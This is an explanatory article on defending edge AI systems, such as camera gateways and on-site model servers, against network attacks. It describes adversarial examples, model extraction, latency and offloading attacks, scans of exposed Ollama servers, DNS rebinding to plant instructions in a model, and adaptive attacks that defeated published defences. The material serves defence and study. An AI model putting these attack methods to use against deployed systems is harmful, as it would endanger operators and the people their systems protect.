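# Defending Edge AI Systems Against Attacks That Arrive Over the Network

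## Edge AI systems and the attacks that reach them over a network

Edge AI is artificial intelligence that runs on or near the device where its data originates, instead of in a distant data centre. These systems mostly perform inference, in which a trained model computes an output from a new input, such as a video frame or a typed question. Developers usually train the model beforehand on large servers, then compress it and ship it to the devices. Many edge AI systems still rely on the cloud for model updates, monitoring or fallback, an arrangement that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security calls hybrid in its guidance on edge AI.

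The hardware varies widely. A camera gateway is a small computer in a shop, factory or road junction that collects video from several cameras and runs a detector on the video. The detector is a model that draws a box around each person or vehicle and attaches a confidence score. A vehicle's perception computer does similar work on camera, radar and lidar data many times a second, and passes the results to the software that steers and brakes. An on-site language-model server sits in a hospital or an office and answers staff questions over the internal network. Operators choose on-site servers partly for legal reasons. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) cites rules in health care and finance that limit the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers.

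Edge AI systems are harder to defend than cloud services, which run in a small number of guarded buildings full of spare machines. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) traces most of the difficulty to a few traits of the hardware and its surroundings. Small processors leave little room for cryptography or monitoring, and an attacker can overload them easily. An intermittent connection complicates authentication and leaves gaps in central logs, so the device has to defend itself without central help. Firmware may go unpatched for long periods, so known vulnerabilities accumulate. Beyond these traits, errors at the edge can have more serious physical consequences than a wrong caption in a cloud photo service, such as a car braking late because its perception computer made a mistake.

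Researchers disagree about whether moving a model to the edge makes it safer. Tsiatsikas and colleagues argue that local inference reduces exposure to network attacks and narrows the attack surface to the device itself. Sen and Dasgupta argue that distribution expands the attack surface. Both can be right because they have different machines in mind. A phone app that classifies its owner's photographs and accepts no connections no longer exposes its model to the network. But a gateway that takes video from cameras and queries from clients can still be attacked over the network, and the cloud provider's security staff no longer protect it.

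### What attackers are after

An attacker may want a wrong output, a copy of the model, or an outage. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) relates attacks of these kinds to the traditional computer security concerns of integrity, confidentiality and availability.

The best-known way to cause a wrong output is with an adversarial example, an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, to make the model err. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual formal definition. For a classifier f and a natural input x with true label y, an adversarial example is an input x′ for which the distance ‖x′ − x‖ is small but f(x′) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the wrong answer t and needs f(x′) = t. For instance, a faint pattern over a picture of a worker might lead a detector to report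 an empty aisle.

In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by reconstructing its behaviour or parameters from its answers to queries or from its stored files. A competitor could send an on-site model many thousands of questions and train a cheaper model on the replies. The owner loses intellectual property, and the attacker can also practise attacks on the copy.

Attackers can cause an outage by flooding an edge AI system with traffic, as they can with any online service. AI models are also vulnerable to a subtler method, the latency attack, in which an input of ordinary size makes the model use far more computation, energy or time than normal. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list a 2023 energy attack on a phone processor, with a reported battery drain of 25 percent.

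Researchers have studied these goals unevenly. Tsiatsikas and colleagues kept 61 studies after screening, of which 17 present attacks and 44 present defences. Six of the attack papers concern adversarial examples and only one concerns availability. None of the defence papers addresses adversarial examples, though this probably overstates the gap. The search required phrases such as "on-device inference" or "TinyML", so it would miss a general defence against adversarial examples that can also run on small hardware. The result still suggests that few people have tested such defences on edge devices.

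### Where the attacker stands

An attacker's capabilities depend on knowledge of the model as well as on position. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can calculate how each small change to the input shifts the output, which makes adversarial examples much easier to find. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box access further by whether the model returns a score for every possible answer or only the final answer. On an edge device, the operator can often change which of these the model returns.

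A remote client has an account, a key, or just the address of an open port. This attacker can choose inputs freely and read the answers, but cannot see or alter other people's traffic. This black-box access is enough to pursue all three goals. Tsiatsikas and colleagues' table includes a 2023 black-box attack with a reported success rate of 99.12 percent using 77 queries, which an ordinary user could send in a few minutes.

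Someone on the network path, between camera and detector or between client and server, can read and change data in transit unless cryptography prevents it. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (Hasan, Salek and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on roadside cameras that someone in this position could carry out. The attack software locates each pedestrian with its own detector, finds the latest earlier frame in which that part of the picture was empty, pastes the empty patch over the pedestrian and blends the edges. On footage from an intersection in South Carolina, the attack cut object detections by up to 97.59 percent. In the paper's scenario, the roadside unit then signals to approaching vehicles that the intersection is clear.

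Mean processing time ranged from 0.074 to 0.172 seconds per frame on a graphics processor, or roughly 6 to 13 frames a second, which is too slow for a camera running at 30. Hasan and colleagues assume that the attacker already has access to the video stream or the edge device, so their results cover the damage after a breach but not its likelihood. Strictly speaking, the altered frames are not adversarial examples, because the pedestrian really is missing from the picture and a perfect detector would report nothing. Since a better model doesn't help, the operator has to protect the video before it reaches the model.

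An intruder who already controls another device on the local network can reach services that the outer firewall hides. The intruder may then pose as a trusted client, and can sometimes redirect traffic to gain a place on the network path. Operators have tended to trust the local network. In January, Krebs on Security (2026) reported on Kimwolf, a botnet (a collection of hijacked devices under common control) of more than 2 million machines, many of them cheap television boxes, which spread to devices behind their owners' routers. Businesses may be affected too. According to Infoblox's *Kimwolf Howls from Inside the Enterprise*, nearly 25 percent of the security vendor's cloud customers had made queries to Kimwolf domains. Such a query suggests that a device on the network was relaying outside traffic, but it is weaker evidence than a confirmed infection, and Infoblox sells protection against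 such threats. Kimwolf's operators used their machines to relay traffic and flood websites, and neither account describes an attack on an AI model, but the operators had the kind of local network access that someone attacking a camera gateway would need.

An attacker who owns an identical device can start preparing an attack without connecting to the victim's. Vendors commonly ship the same model on every unit, so anyone who buys one and extracts the model has white-box access to all the others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, call this a cross-node attack. In their experiments on image classifiers, adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist adversarial examples by training on them, stopped none of the attacks prepared on a twin device. A success rate of exactly zero warrants some caution, because *Laundering AI Authority with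 Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists adversarial training as empirically robust against informed attackers, though it reduces accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues propose giving every device a slightly different model. On average, this made about 49 percent of attacks fail, with a deviation of about 3 percent on the model's normal task. The attack success rate rose from about half to 80 percent when the attacker had the vendor's original model.

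An attacker can combine these positions by developing an input offline on an identical device, then sending it to the target once as a remote client. A defence that relies on detecting a suspicious series of queries will miss this attack because the target receives only one.

### The local guard

A local guard is software on the device, or on the gateway in front of it, that inspects traffic and model activity and applies countermeasures without waiting for a cloud service or a person. The literature has no single name for it. Network engineers call parts of it intrusion prevention or rate limiting, while machine-learning researchers use terms such as input filtering and adversarial detection for other parts. In *3D Guard-Layer*, Kurshan, Xie and Franzon (2025) propose a hardware version in which a second layer of silicon, next to the AI chip, would monitor the chip's heat, power use and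 activity and switch to backup models during an attack.

Their design is a proposal, but their argument for putting the guard nearby applies to ordinary software too. They write that most edge systems have little protection of their own beyond encryption and depend on cloud services for the rest. The round trip to the cloud causes a delay that a fast attack can exploit. Worse, an attacker who cuts the connection leaves the system without its cloud protection.

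The guard can sit in several places, and the choice determines what evidence it has.

| Place | Signals available | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The device itself | Decoded inputs, model scores, running time of each stage, memory use, temperature | Traffic to other devices; it also has the least computation to spare |
| A gateway in front of several devices | Source addresses, connection attempts and request rates across all of them | The content of encrypted traffic, unless the gateway decrypts it, and the model's internal activity |
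| The entry to a shared server | The account or key behind each request, full inputs, past queries, queue length, answers | Tampering at the sensor, and requests that reach the model by another route |

Sen and Dasgupta recommend putting light protections on sensors and heavier ones on capable gateways. This saves computation, and an intruder who takes over a sensor does not automatically gain control of the protections on the gateway.

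A countermeasure is proactive if it takes effect before anyone uses the harmful answer or before the attack completes. Repair comes later, when engineers patch the software, retrain the model or cancel a stolen key. The time available to the guard depends heavily on the goal of the attack. If the attack causes a wrong output in a vehicle, the guard must act before the brakes or steering respond, which may leave a fraction of a second. Copying a model through its answers takes many queries, so a guard that detects the attempt halfway through can still deny the attacker a good copy. In a latency attack, the guard must act before delayed work starts to push out legitimate requests. No person can intervene within the shortest of these times, so the guard has to act on its own and will sometimes act wrongly.

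### One request through a camera gateway

In a hypothetical warehouse, a gateway receives ten frames a second from each of four cameras, and its detector halts a conveyor belt when a person steps too close. The same model also answers image queries from staff tablets and a contractor's app, which can upload a photograph and receive bounding boxes, labels and scores.

Suppose the contractor's app sends a photograph. The guard first checks whether the client is allowed to reach the model's port and can prove its identity. It then counts the request against the quota for its source, meaning the account, key or address behind it, and refuses the request if that quota is used up. The guard also rejects malformed files and may transform or test the image to counter adversarial patterns. It then compares the image with the source's earlier queries, since a long run of near-identical images can indicate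 that someone is probing the model for weaknesses. The detector runs next, with a cap on how many candidate objects may enter its compute-heavy stages. The guard can then remove detail from the answer before sending it, for example by returning labels without precise scores.

The model always runs in an isolated process that cannot access the conveyor's controls or the gateway's keys, which limits the damage if a malicious file takes over the image decoder. If any check fails, the guard needs a fallback, and refusing the query is usually enough.

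Refusing flagged inputs is not good enough for the camera frames, because each refusal leaves the conveyor unwatched for a moment, which an attacker might want. False alarms also matter more. The cameras together produce 144,000 frames an hour, so even a false-positive rate (the share of legitimate inputs that a detector wrongly flags) of 0.1 percent would mean 144 false alarms an hour. If each one stopped the belt, the staff would presumably soon switch the guard off.

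The two kinds of input also go to the same model, which creates a risk that neither has alone. An attacker can use the query service to learn what the detector fails to recognise, then exploit those failures in front of a camera or on the path between camera and gateway. The query service can therefore help an attacker even though it controls no machinery.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who has learned how the guard works will try to get around it. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses a stricter definition, in which the attacker builds the attack after the defender has completely specified the defence and is limited only by the threat model (the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do).

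Suppose a guard blurs every image slightly before the detector runs. An attacker who doesn't know about the blur will craft a fine pattern to fool the bare detector, the blur will wipe it out, and the defence will look excellent. An attacker who does know will include the blur in the calculation and search for a pattern that survives it. Testing against only the first attacker therefore gives almost no information about how hard the guarded system is to fool.

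Published defences have failed in this way for years. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen from leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented every one, even though nearly all the designers had run their own adaptive tests. Often the designers had reused an attack built against an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Defences for language models have failed similarly. Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve recent ones, most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although the original tests had mostly reported near-zero attack success. For images, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

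Averaging the results of each attack separately can also make a model look more robust than it is. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the test images, its accuracy is 50 percent against either attack alone. A real attacker can try both on each image and use whichever works, which reduces accuracy to zero. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends choosing the best attack for each image before averaging.

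Building adaptive attacks has so far required skill, which gives a small operator some protection in practice. Tramèr and colleagues claimed in 2020 that such attacks cannot be automated, but *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) now tests whether language-model agents can break published image defences by themselves. Planning a device with a ten-year service life around a shortage of skilled attackers would be unwise.

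Some controls depend much more than others on the attacker not knowing how they work. A detector of suspicious inputs loses much of its value once the attacker can learn what it looks for and avoid it. A limit on requests or computation still applies to an attacker who has read its source code, though the attacker may try to get around it, for example with a Sybil attack, which spreads requests over many identities that one person controls.

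## Closing and filtering the network path to the model

The simplest control that still works against an informed attacker is to close every route from the attacker to the model. Many operators leave one open without realising it.

### How local model servers end up on the internet

A model server is a program that keeps a model in memory and answers requests for it over a network. Ollama, one of the most popular, runs language models on anything from a laptop to a rented cloud machine. A fresh installation listens only at 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, which only programs on the same machine can reach. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways of losing this protection. Ollama's standard recipe for Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run, opens port 11434 on every network interface. Tutorials on using Ollama from a second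 computer tell readers to set its address to 0.0.0.0, which does the same. Ollama has no built-in login, so anyone who can reach the port can ask questions and download, copy, create or delete models.

A firewall on the machine may not help. Cornelißen warns in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) that Docker routes traffic around ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, so a port that an operator has blocked in ufw can still be open. The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026) reports that Intruder, a security vendor, found that many self-hosted AI projects ship with authentication switched off.

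In the most recent count, on 10 November 2026, the security company Rapid7 scanned for open AI servers and read the list of installed models on each. Cornelißen reports that Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers, and that 4,209 of them (54.8 percent) showed signs of access by outsiders.

Xu and colleagues had earlier scanned the whole IPv4 address space every day for a year, counting addresses that gave a proper Ollama reply on port 11434. They found 10,473 on 14 February 2025 and 16,059 on 13 February 2026. Counts differ a lot between scanners, so they are weak evidence that exposure then halved by November. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) gives 12,269 for February 2026, compared with Xu and colleagues' 16,059. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reports growth over nine months for the broader class of AI tools.

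The much larger figures in circulation are running totals. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* lists 175,108 hosts seen over 293 days of scanning. Xu and colleagues' total for the year was 152,137 addresses, half of which they saw on five days or fewer. Not every open server gives a stranger a working model. When Censys tested about 10,600 public Ollama hosts for *Ollama Drama* (2025), about 1,500 answered at least one of two test questions. Figures for other model servers are scarcer and older. In 2024, Trend Micro counted 80 exposed servers running llama.cpp, another program for hosting language models, and 57 appeared to lack authentication.

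It is unclear how many of these machines are edge systems. SentinelLABS places 56 percent of hosts on fixed-access telecom networks, which include home internet providers, but a second classification in the same study puts only 32 percent on telecom and residential networks. Xu and colleagues classified addresses by host name and put under 10 percent in those groups, but more than half of the addresses had no host name. All these scans also miss servers that are open only to a local network, though an intruder on a hijacked television box could reach those too.

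On 1,817 of the servers in Rapid7's scan, someone had made Ollama fetch a model from a bare IP address. According to Cornelißen, such a fetch shows whoever runs that address that the server accepts commands and can open outbound connections. On 55 servers, the model list contained encoded paths to sensitive files such as the system's password file, although there is no proof that the attackers obtained the files. Pillar Security, another vendor, traced a business that scans for servers without authentication, tests the quality of their answers and resells access at a discount, as The Hacker News describes in *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026). The server's owner pays for the electricity and has less computing time left for legitimate users.

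Few owners seem to maintain these servers. Xu and colleagues tracked the addresses that ran versions older than the fixes for five known flaws. At most 2.9 percent had upgraded in place by the end of the study. An operator who leaves a port open today may well be exposing years-old software later.

### Listening locally, authenticating clients and blocking the rest

The first control is to have the model server listen only on the loopback address. In the warehouse example, the gateway's model server would listen at 127.0.0.1, and a small proxy on the same gateway would accept connections from the tablets and the contractor's app. With Docker, the operator publishes the port as 127.0.0.1:11434 instead of plain 11434. Cornelißen adds that before Docker version 28.0.0, machines on the same network segment could sometimes reach a port published this way, which matters on a factory network.

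The operator should then test from outside the network, for instance through a phone's hotspot, and again from an ordinary device on the local network. The test should cover IPv6, the newer address system, because a port closed over IPv4 can still be open over IPv6. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) confirms one exposed Ollama server among devices at the edge of IPv6 networks. The count is low, but the devices surveyed were mainly routers and gateways, which rarely host language models.

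A web browser on the same machine can still reach a server that listens only on local addresses. In DNS rebinding, a user opens a malicious page, and the attacker then changes the page's domain name to point to a local address. The browser treats the local server as part of the same website, so the page's code can send it commands and read the replies. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a setup in which an attacker could use DNS rebinding to plant lasting instructions in a model. A gateway with no browser avoids most of this risk. On machines with a browser, the server can reject requests addressed to an unfamiliar domain name, or require a login even from local programs.

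The next control is authentication, which in its simplest form uses an API key, a secret string that the client sends with each request. The connection must be encrypted, since anyone who reads the key in transit can use it. The key must also be hard to guess. Wiz, a cloud security company, tried the example administrator key "sk-1234" on 3,074 exposed gateways running LiteLLM, which forwards requests to AI models. The key worked on 294 of them, as reported in The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026).

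Mutual certificates are stronger. An ordinary encrypted web connection requires only the server to prove its identity, but mutual certificates require the client to do so too. The client holds a private key and a certificate, a file in which an authority the operator trusts confirms that the matching public key belongs to the client. When it connects, the client signs a record of the opening messages with its private key. The server checks this signature against the public key in the certificate, then checks the authority's signature on the certificate. Each connection begins with new random values, so an attacker cannot reuse a recording of an earlier one, and the private key never crosses the network.

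The most demanding cryptography happens once per connection, so it adds little load to a camera that keeps one connection open all day. Managing the certificates takes more effort. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends a unique identity for every AI system, with short-lived credentials where possible and automatic replacement. It also warns against fixed credentials in firmware. If every camera of one model shares a key, anyone who buys a camera and extracts the key can impersonate all the others. Short lifetimes cause problems at sites with poor connections, however. A camera with a one-day certificate cannot renew it through a cloud service during a two-day outage, and a gateway that rejects expired certificates would then refuse its video. An operator can issue certificates on site instead, but must then protect another important key.

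Authentication seems to be rare on exposed servers. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) cites a scan by Mysterium VPN in which only 2 percent of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints had a login at the web-server level. Mysterium sells a product that hides such servers. Its scan also misses servers that operators have already put behind a private network, so the figure describes careless deployments better than typical ones.

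An allowlist then specifies which clients may connect, and a default rule blocks all others. This is easier for an edge system than for a public website because the operator usually knows every legitimate client. The warehouse gateway needs rules for four cameras, a few tablets and the contractor's app. Addresses alone are weak proof of identity, since an intruder on the local network can often take over a trusted one. They are still worth checking because doing so takes little computation and blocks most unknown clients before the gateway has to do any cryptography.

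Outbound traffic should be filtered too. If the gateway can connect only to the few sites that supply its models and updates, an attacker who finds the port open cannot make it fetch a model from any other address.

### Traffic floods and early packet filtering

An attacker without valid credentials can still send packets. In a volumetric denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends more traffic than the link or the machine can handle, whether or not any of it forms a valid request.

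Suppose each of the four warehouse cameras sends ten 100-kilobyte frames a second. Together they produce about 2,700 full-size packets a second. An attacker who sends the smallest possible packets can fit almost 1.5 million a second on a gigabit link, more than 500 times as many. A single 1.5 GHz processor core would then have 672 nanoseconds, or about 1,000 clock cycles, to handle each packet.

Linux normally spends much of such a budget before an ordinary firewall rule applies. It creates a data structure to track the packet and passes it through several layers of networking code. XDP (eXpress Data Path) lets a program act earlier, when the packet has only just arrived from the network card. The program uses eBPF, a system for running small programs safely inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Filtering works as follows:

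1. The operator loads the program. The kernel first verifies that it will always finish and cannot read or write memory outside its limits, and rejects it otherwise.
2. A packet arrives, and the network driver runs the program on it.
3. The program reads the packet's headers, which contain the source address, protocol and port, and looks them up in a table called a map.
4. The program passes the packet on to the rest of the kernel or drops it, and updates a counter. It can also redirect the packet to another interface.
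5. An ordinary program outside the kernel, in what programmers call user space, reads the counters and adds or removes table entries. The new rules apply to the next packet, and nobody has to reload the filter.

For the warehouse, the table could list the permitted clients, and the program would drop traffic from any other source to the model's port. The table could also store a token bucket for each source to limit how fast permitted clients can send.

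Dropping a packet early takes little processor time, but if the filter and the object detector share a core, a flood still takes time from the detector. Where a small board's network driver does not support XDP directly, Linux can run the XDP program in a slower generic mode, after doing some of the work that XDP is meant to avoid. Test results from a large server are therefore a poor guide to how a camera gateway will perform. An operator should flood the actual device at full line rate while the model is running, and record the detector's frame rate and the number of dropped packets.

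The system also needs a way to decide what goes into the table. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (Tolay, 2026) proposes a gateway on which a machine-learning detector estimates the risk of each traffic flow from features such as packet counts, timing and the number of destinations. A separate controller then updates the table under rules that keep its actions temporary and reversible. The detector runs in user space, so the code that runs on every packet stays short and easy to check.

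The June 2026 framework is conceptual and reports no measurements, but Tolay identifies the overhead that a real test would have to cover. Computing the traffic features takes processor time and memory, and collecting them over a longer period delays the response. Fixed thresholds need fewer resources, but an attacker can stay below them by sending slowly, and an unusual burst of legitimate traffic can trigger them.

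A filter on the gateway can't help once a flood has filled the link leading to it. If the warehouse has a 100 megabit per second internet connection and the attacker sends 500 megabits per second, legitimate packets are lost before they reach the gateway, and only the internet provider can remove the excess. A separate local network for the cameras is worthwhile because it may keep the flood from affecting them.

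Some protocols do not require the sender to receive a reply, so an attacker can put a false source address on a packet. If a guard automatically blocks the source of a flood, the attacker can make it block its own cameras by forging their addresses. The attacker can also fill the table of blocked sources with invented addresses. A short allowlist tied to particular network interfaces avoids both problems. An outsider's packet with a forged camera address still arrives on the internet-facing interface, so the filter can drop it.

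### Altered video on the way to the model

Blocking strangers does not protect the video from someone between the camera and the gateway. On a local network, an intruder can get into this position by sending false announcements that link the gateway's network address to the intruder's hardware. The camera then sends its frames to the intruder, who alters them and passes them on.

To erase pedestrians from the video, as Hasan and colleagues' software did, the intruder has to read the frames and then deliver the changed version without the receiver noticing. Encryption keeps the intruder from reading the frames and locating pedestrians in them. It does not always prevent changes, because with some ciphers, flipping a bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the picture. Message authentication lets the gateway detect such changes. The camera and gateway first agree on a secret key k.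 For packet number n with contents m, the camera computes a short tag t = MAC(k, n, m) and sends it with the packet. The gateway computes the tag again from what it received and discards the packet if the two tags differ.

An attacker without the key has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of guessing a 128-bit tag. The gateway also rejects packet numbers it has already accepted, which prevents the simpler attack of recording an empty aisle and replaying the video later with its valid tags. Modern secure protocols such as TLS combine encryption and authentication, and many processors have instructions that speed up both. If a cheap camera lacks these instructions, a small device beside it can encrypt and authenticate the video, leaving only the short cable between them unprotected.

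An attacker on the path can still delay or discard packets. If the gateway keeps using the last good frame, it may continue to register an empty aisle while someone walks up to the conveyor. The gateway should treat missing or late frames as a fault. At ten frames a second, it can detect a gap within a few tenths of a second and stop the belt.

Authentication proves which device sent the data and that nobody changed it on the way. It gives no protection if the attacker controls the camera or the gateway, where the video is in readable form. Hasan and colleagues' scenario includes access to the edge device, so encrypting the link would stop only some versions of their attack. Authentication also doesn't stop a malicious client that is authorised to connect. If the contractor's app uploads an adversarial example, it arrives over a secure connection with a valid certificate. Authenticated video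 can also show a misleading scene. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes that an attacker can mislead a vision system by placing patterns in the camera's view, without breaking into anything.

### Harmful requests in ordinary packets

Scanners looking for open language models have sent a question about the number of states in the United States about 27,000 times. According to IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026), the answer shows that a model is present and helps identify which one. There is no reason for a packet filter to drop the question, since any member of staff might ask it.

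Requests for confidential data can look just as innocent. SentinelLABS gives the example of asking a model to summarise the project roadmap or list the API keys mentioned in the code. A model with access to the company's files may comply.

Attacks on the warehouse's detector pose the same problem. An adversarial photograph, or an image built to slow the model down, can have the same format and size as a harmless one. Someone trying to copy the model can do so by sending only normal photographs. On an encrypted connection, the packet filter can read only addresses, ports, sizes and timing. Decrypting the traffic at the gateway would reveal the photograph, but predicting its effect on the model is far beyond a program with about 1,000 clock cycles per packet.

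## Limiting how many requests each source can make

A guard can enforce a quota for each source just by counting requests, so the quota works whatever they contain. The usual method is the token bucket, which network equipment has long used to cap traffic.

### How a token bucket works

The guard keeps an imaginary bucket of tokens for each source. The bucket holds at most B tokens and refills at R tokens per second. When a request arrives, the guard does the following:

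1. It adds the tokens that have accumulated since the source's previous request and discards any above B.
2. If the bucket now holds at least one token, it removes one and admits the request.
3. If the bucket holds less than one token, it refuses the request and leaves the bucket unchanged.

R sets the long-term rate and B sets the largest burst. The limit needs to allow some bursts because people don't send requests at even intervals. For example, an employee may photograph ten shelves in a row and then send nothing for an hour.

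In a window of W seconds, a source can use at most B tokens that were in its bucket at the start and at most R·W tokens that arrive during the window. Each admitted request uses one token, so the source can get at most B + R·W requests through, however the attacker times them. With B = 20 and R = 2, the limit is 20 + 2 × 60 = 140 requests in a minute.

A small device can do this with little memory and computation. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university networking textbook, describes an equivalent method that stores only one timestamp per source, the time when its bucket will next be full. Each admitted request moves that time 1/R seconds later. If the bucket needs more than (B − 1)/R seconds to fill, which is 9.5 seconds in the example, it holds less than one token and the guard refuses the request. The guard can also delete the record of any source whose bucket has refilled,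 since a new bucket would be identical. In the example, a bucket refills within ten seconds after its source stops sending requests.

The guard can delay excess requests instead of refusing them, or admit them at a lower priority. Storing delayed photographs takes memory, which a camera gateway may not have. The guard can also give each source two buckets and require a token from both. One bucket limits bursts, and the other refills slowly to limit the total over a day. The slow bucket matters more against someone copying a model, who needs many queries but may be in no hurry.

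The right B and R depend on the hardware. If the warehouse gateway can process 50 images a second and its cameras need 40, it can handle ten queries a second. Five clients with R = 2 can use all of that capacity in the long run without exceeding it. But if all five spend a full bucket at once, 100 queries arrive together, and the last waits about ten seconds. A smaller B shortens that wait but refuses more bursts from legitimate clients. Whatever the value of B, camera frames need priority over queries, or they will wait in the same line while the conveyor runs.

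### One attacker with many identities

An attacker with 50 identities has 50 buckets, which together admit 50 × 140 = 7,000 requests a minute. This overloads the model even though every identity stays within its limit. This is a Sybil attack, and smaller buckets don't solve the problem because the attacker can add more identities.

Buckets normally start full, as *A Single Rate Three Color Marker* (Heinanen and Guerin, 1999) specifies, so an attacker who keeps registering new identities can send 20 requests with each and never wait for a refill. Starting new buckets almost empty would slow this down, but it would also delay an honest newcomer's first few queries.

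Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed that in peer-to-peer networks, where computers cooperate without a central authority, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. An edge operator can usually act as the central authority. However, *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that certifying identities works only if the authority gives each participant exactly one. The warehouse manager can ensure this by walking round with a list of cameras and tablets, but a service that automatically issues keys to anyone with an email address can't.

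The other remedy is a global bucket, which all sources share. If it holds 40 tokens and refills at ten a second, at most 640 requests get through in a minute, whether they come from five identities or 5,000. But an attacker can drain the shared bucket and leave no tokens for honest clients. A per-source bucket in front of it prevents a single identity from doing this, but not a large group.

### What counts as a source on a local network

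IP addresses are the easiest identity for an attacker to multiply. One machine on a local network can claim many unused addresses, and on a typical IPv6 network it has 2⁶⁴ to choose from. A public website can count all requests from a block of that size as coming from one source. On a local network, all the devices normally share one block, so they would also share one request limit. Hardware addresses, which identify network cards, are no better because software can change them.

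Addresses also cause the opposite problem, since many people may share one. Giotsas and Fayed explain in *One IP address, many users* that internet providers short of addresses put hundreds or even thousands of customers behind a single IPv4 address. On Cloudflare's network, which filters traffic for websites, these shared addresses are rate limited three times as often as others, even though the median share of automated requests is about the same for both, at 4.8 and 4.7 percent. These figures are for public addresses, but the warehouse would have a similar problem if all the contractor's workers reached the gateway through one router.

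Limiting requests by API key makes it harder for an attacker to pose as many sources, because an attacker cannot invent a valid key. However, keys are easy to copy. If ten tablets use the same key, they share one request limit, and one faulty tablet can use it up and lock out the other nine. An intruder who steals the key can do this deliberately.

Certificates are the best choice for devices that the operator controls. The matching private key can stay in protected hardware, where it is difficult to copy, so an attacker who wants another bucket must take over another device. A botnet that has hijacked 30 tablets still has 30 genuine identities, and therefore 30 buckets. Whichever credential the operator chooses, the guard must verify it before counting the request against its owner's bucket. Otherwise an attacker could empty another client's bucket by sending requests in that client's name.

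### The same number of requests can cause more work

Limiting the number of requests limits the total work only if each request takes about the same amount of work, which isn't the case in a latency attack. Even with models that take a fixed time per image, the work per request can vary widely if the system uses offloading, in which a small model on the edge device handles the easy inputs and sends the uncertain ones to a larger model on a shared server.

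Token buckets can limit offloading for reasons unrelated to security. *Adaptive Edge Offloading for Image Classification Under Rate Limit* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) puts one on the camera to avoid congesting the network. With one pair of models, both classified 70 percent of test images correctly, and only the larger model classified another 25.5 percent correctly. The camera therefore had to learn to save its tokens for those images.

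*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026, preprint) examined what happens when an attacker makes easy images look difficult. The edge device ran a small image classifier that took 1.30 milliseconds per image, while a larger model on a data-centre graphics processor took 27.4 milliseconds.

A confidence gate decides which images the device offloads. The small model assigns a probability to each possible label, adjusted to correct its overconfidence. If p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities for an image x, the margin is m(x) = p₁ − p₂, and the device offloads the image when m(x) < τ. The threshold τ was 0.72. If the model assigns 0.85 to "bicycle" and 0.05 to "motorcycle", the margin is 0.80 and the device uses the small model's answer. If the probabilities shift to 0.80 and 0.12, the margin falls to 0.68 and the device offloads the image, although "bicycle" is still the top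 label.

Gu and colleagues used white-box access to the small model to calculate slight changes to each image that would shrink the margin, moving no colour value by more than 8 levels out of 255. Offloading rose from 46.3 to 99.9 percent of 1,000 test images, and changes of at most one level worked almost as well. An attacker who did not know the weights, and who tried random patterns and observed only whether the device offloaded the image, raised offloading to 88.5 percent with at most 31 observations per image. An attacker could potentially detect offloading from the longer response time, but the preprint does not test this over a real network.

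An attacker who can upload any photograph may not need to alter the images. The small model offloads about 46 percent of ordinary test images, so an attacker with a copy of it could collect images that it offloads and send only those.

The extra load on the server follows from a short equation. If honest clients send λ_b requests a second and offload a fraction q_b of them, while attackers send λ_a and offload a fraction q_a, the server receives

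λ_c = λ_b·q_b + λ_a·q_a

offloads a second. Let Λ be the total request rate, φ the attackers' share of it, and μ the number of images the server can process in a second. The server reaches its capacity when φ equals

φ* = (μ/Λ − q_b) / (q_a − q_b).

In the preprint's main case, clients make Λ = 50 requests a second in total, and the server can handle μ = 36.5. Clients normally offload 46 percent of their requests, or 23 a second, which is 63 percent of the server's capacity. If attackers offload everything, the server is full when the malicious fraction of clients reaches φ* = (0.73 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.5. Each attacker still sends one request a second, like an honest client, so a limit on requests would not stop any of them.

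Waiting times rise steeply near capacity because the server no longer has idle time to clear a backlog. In the simulation, the p99 latency of honest clients' offloads (the response time that 99 percent of requests do not exceed) rose 10.46-fold, from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds. Each malicious request caused at most 2.17 times as much server work as an ordinary one.

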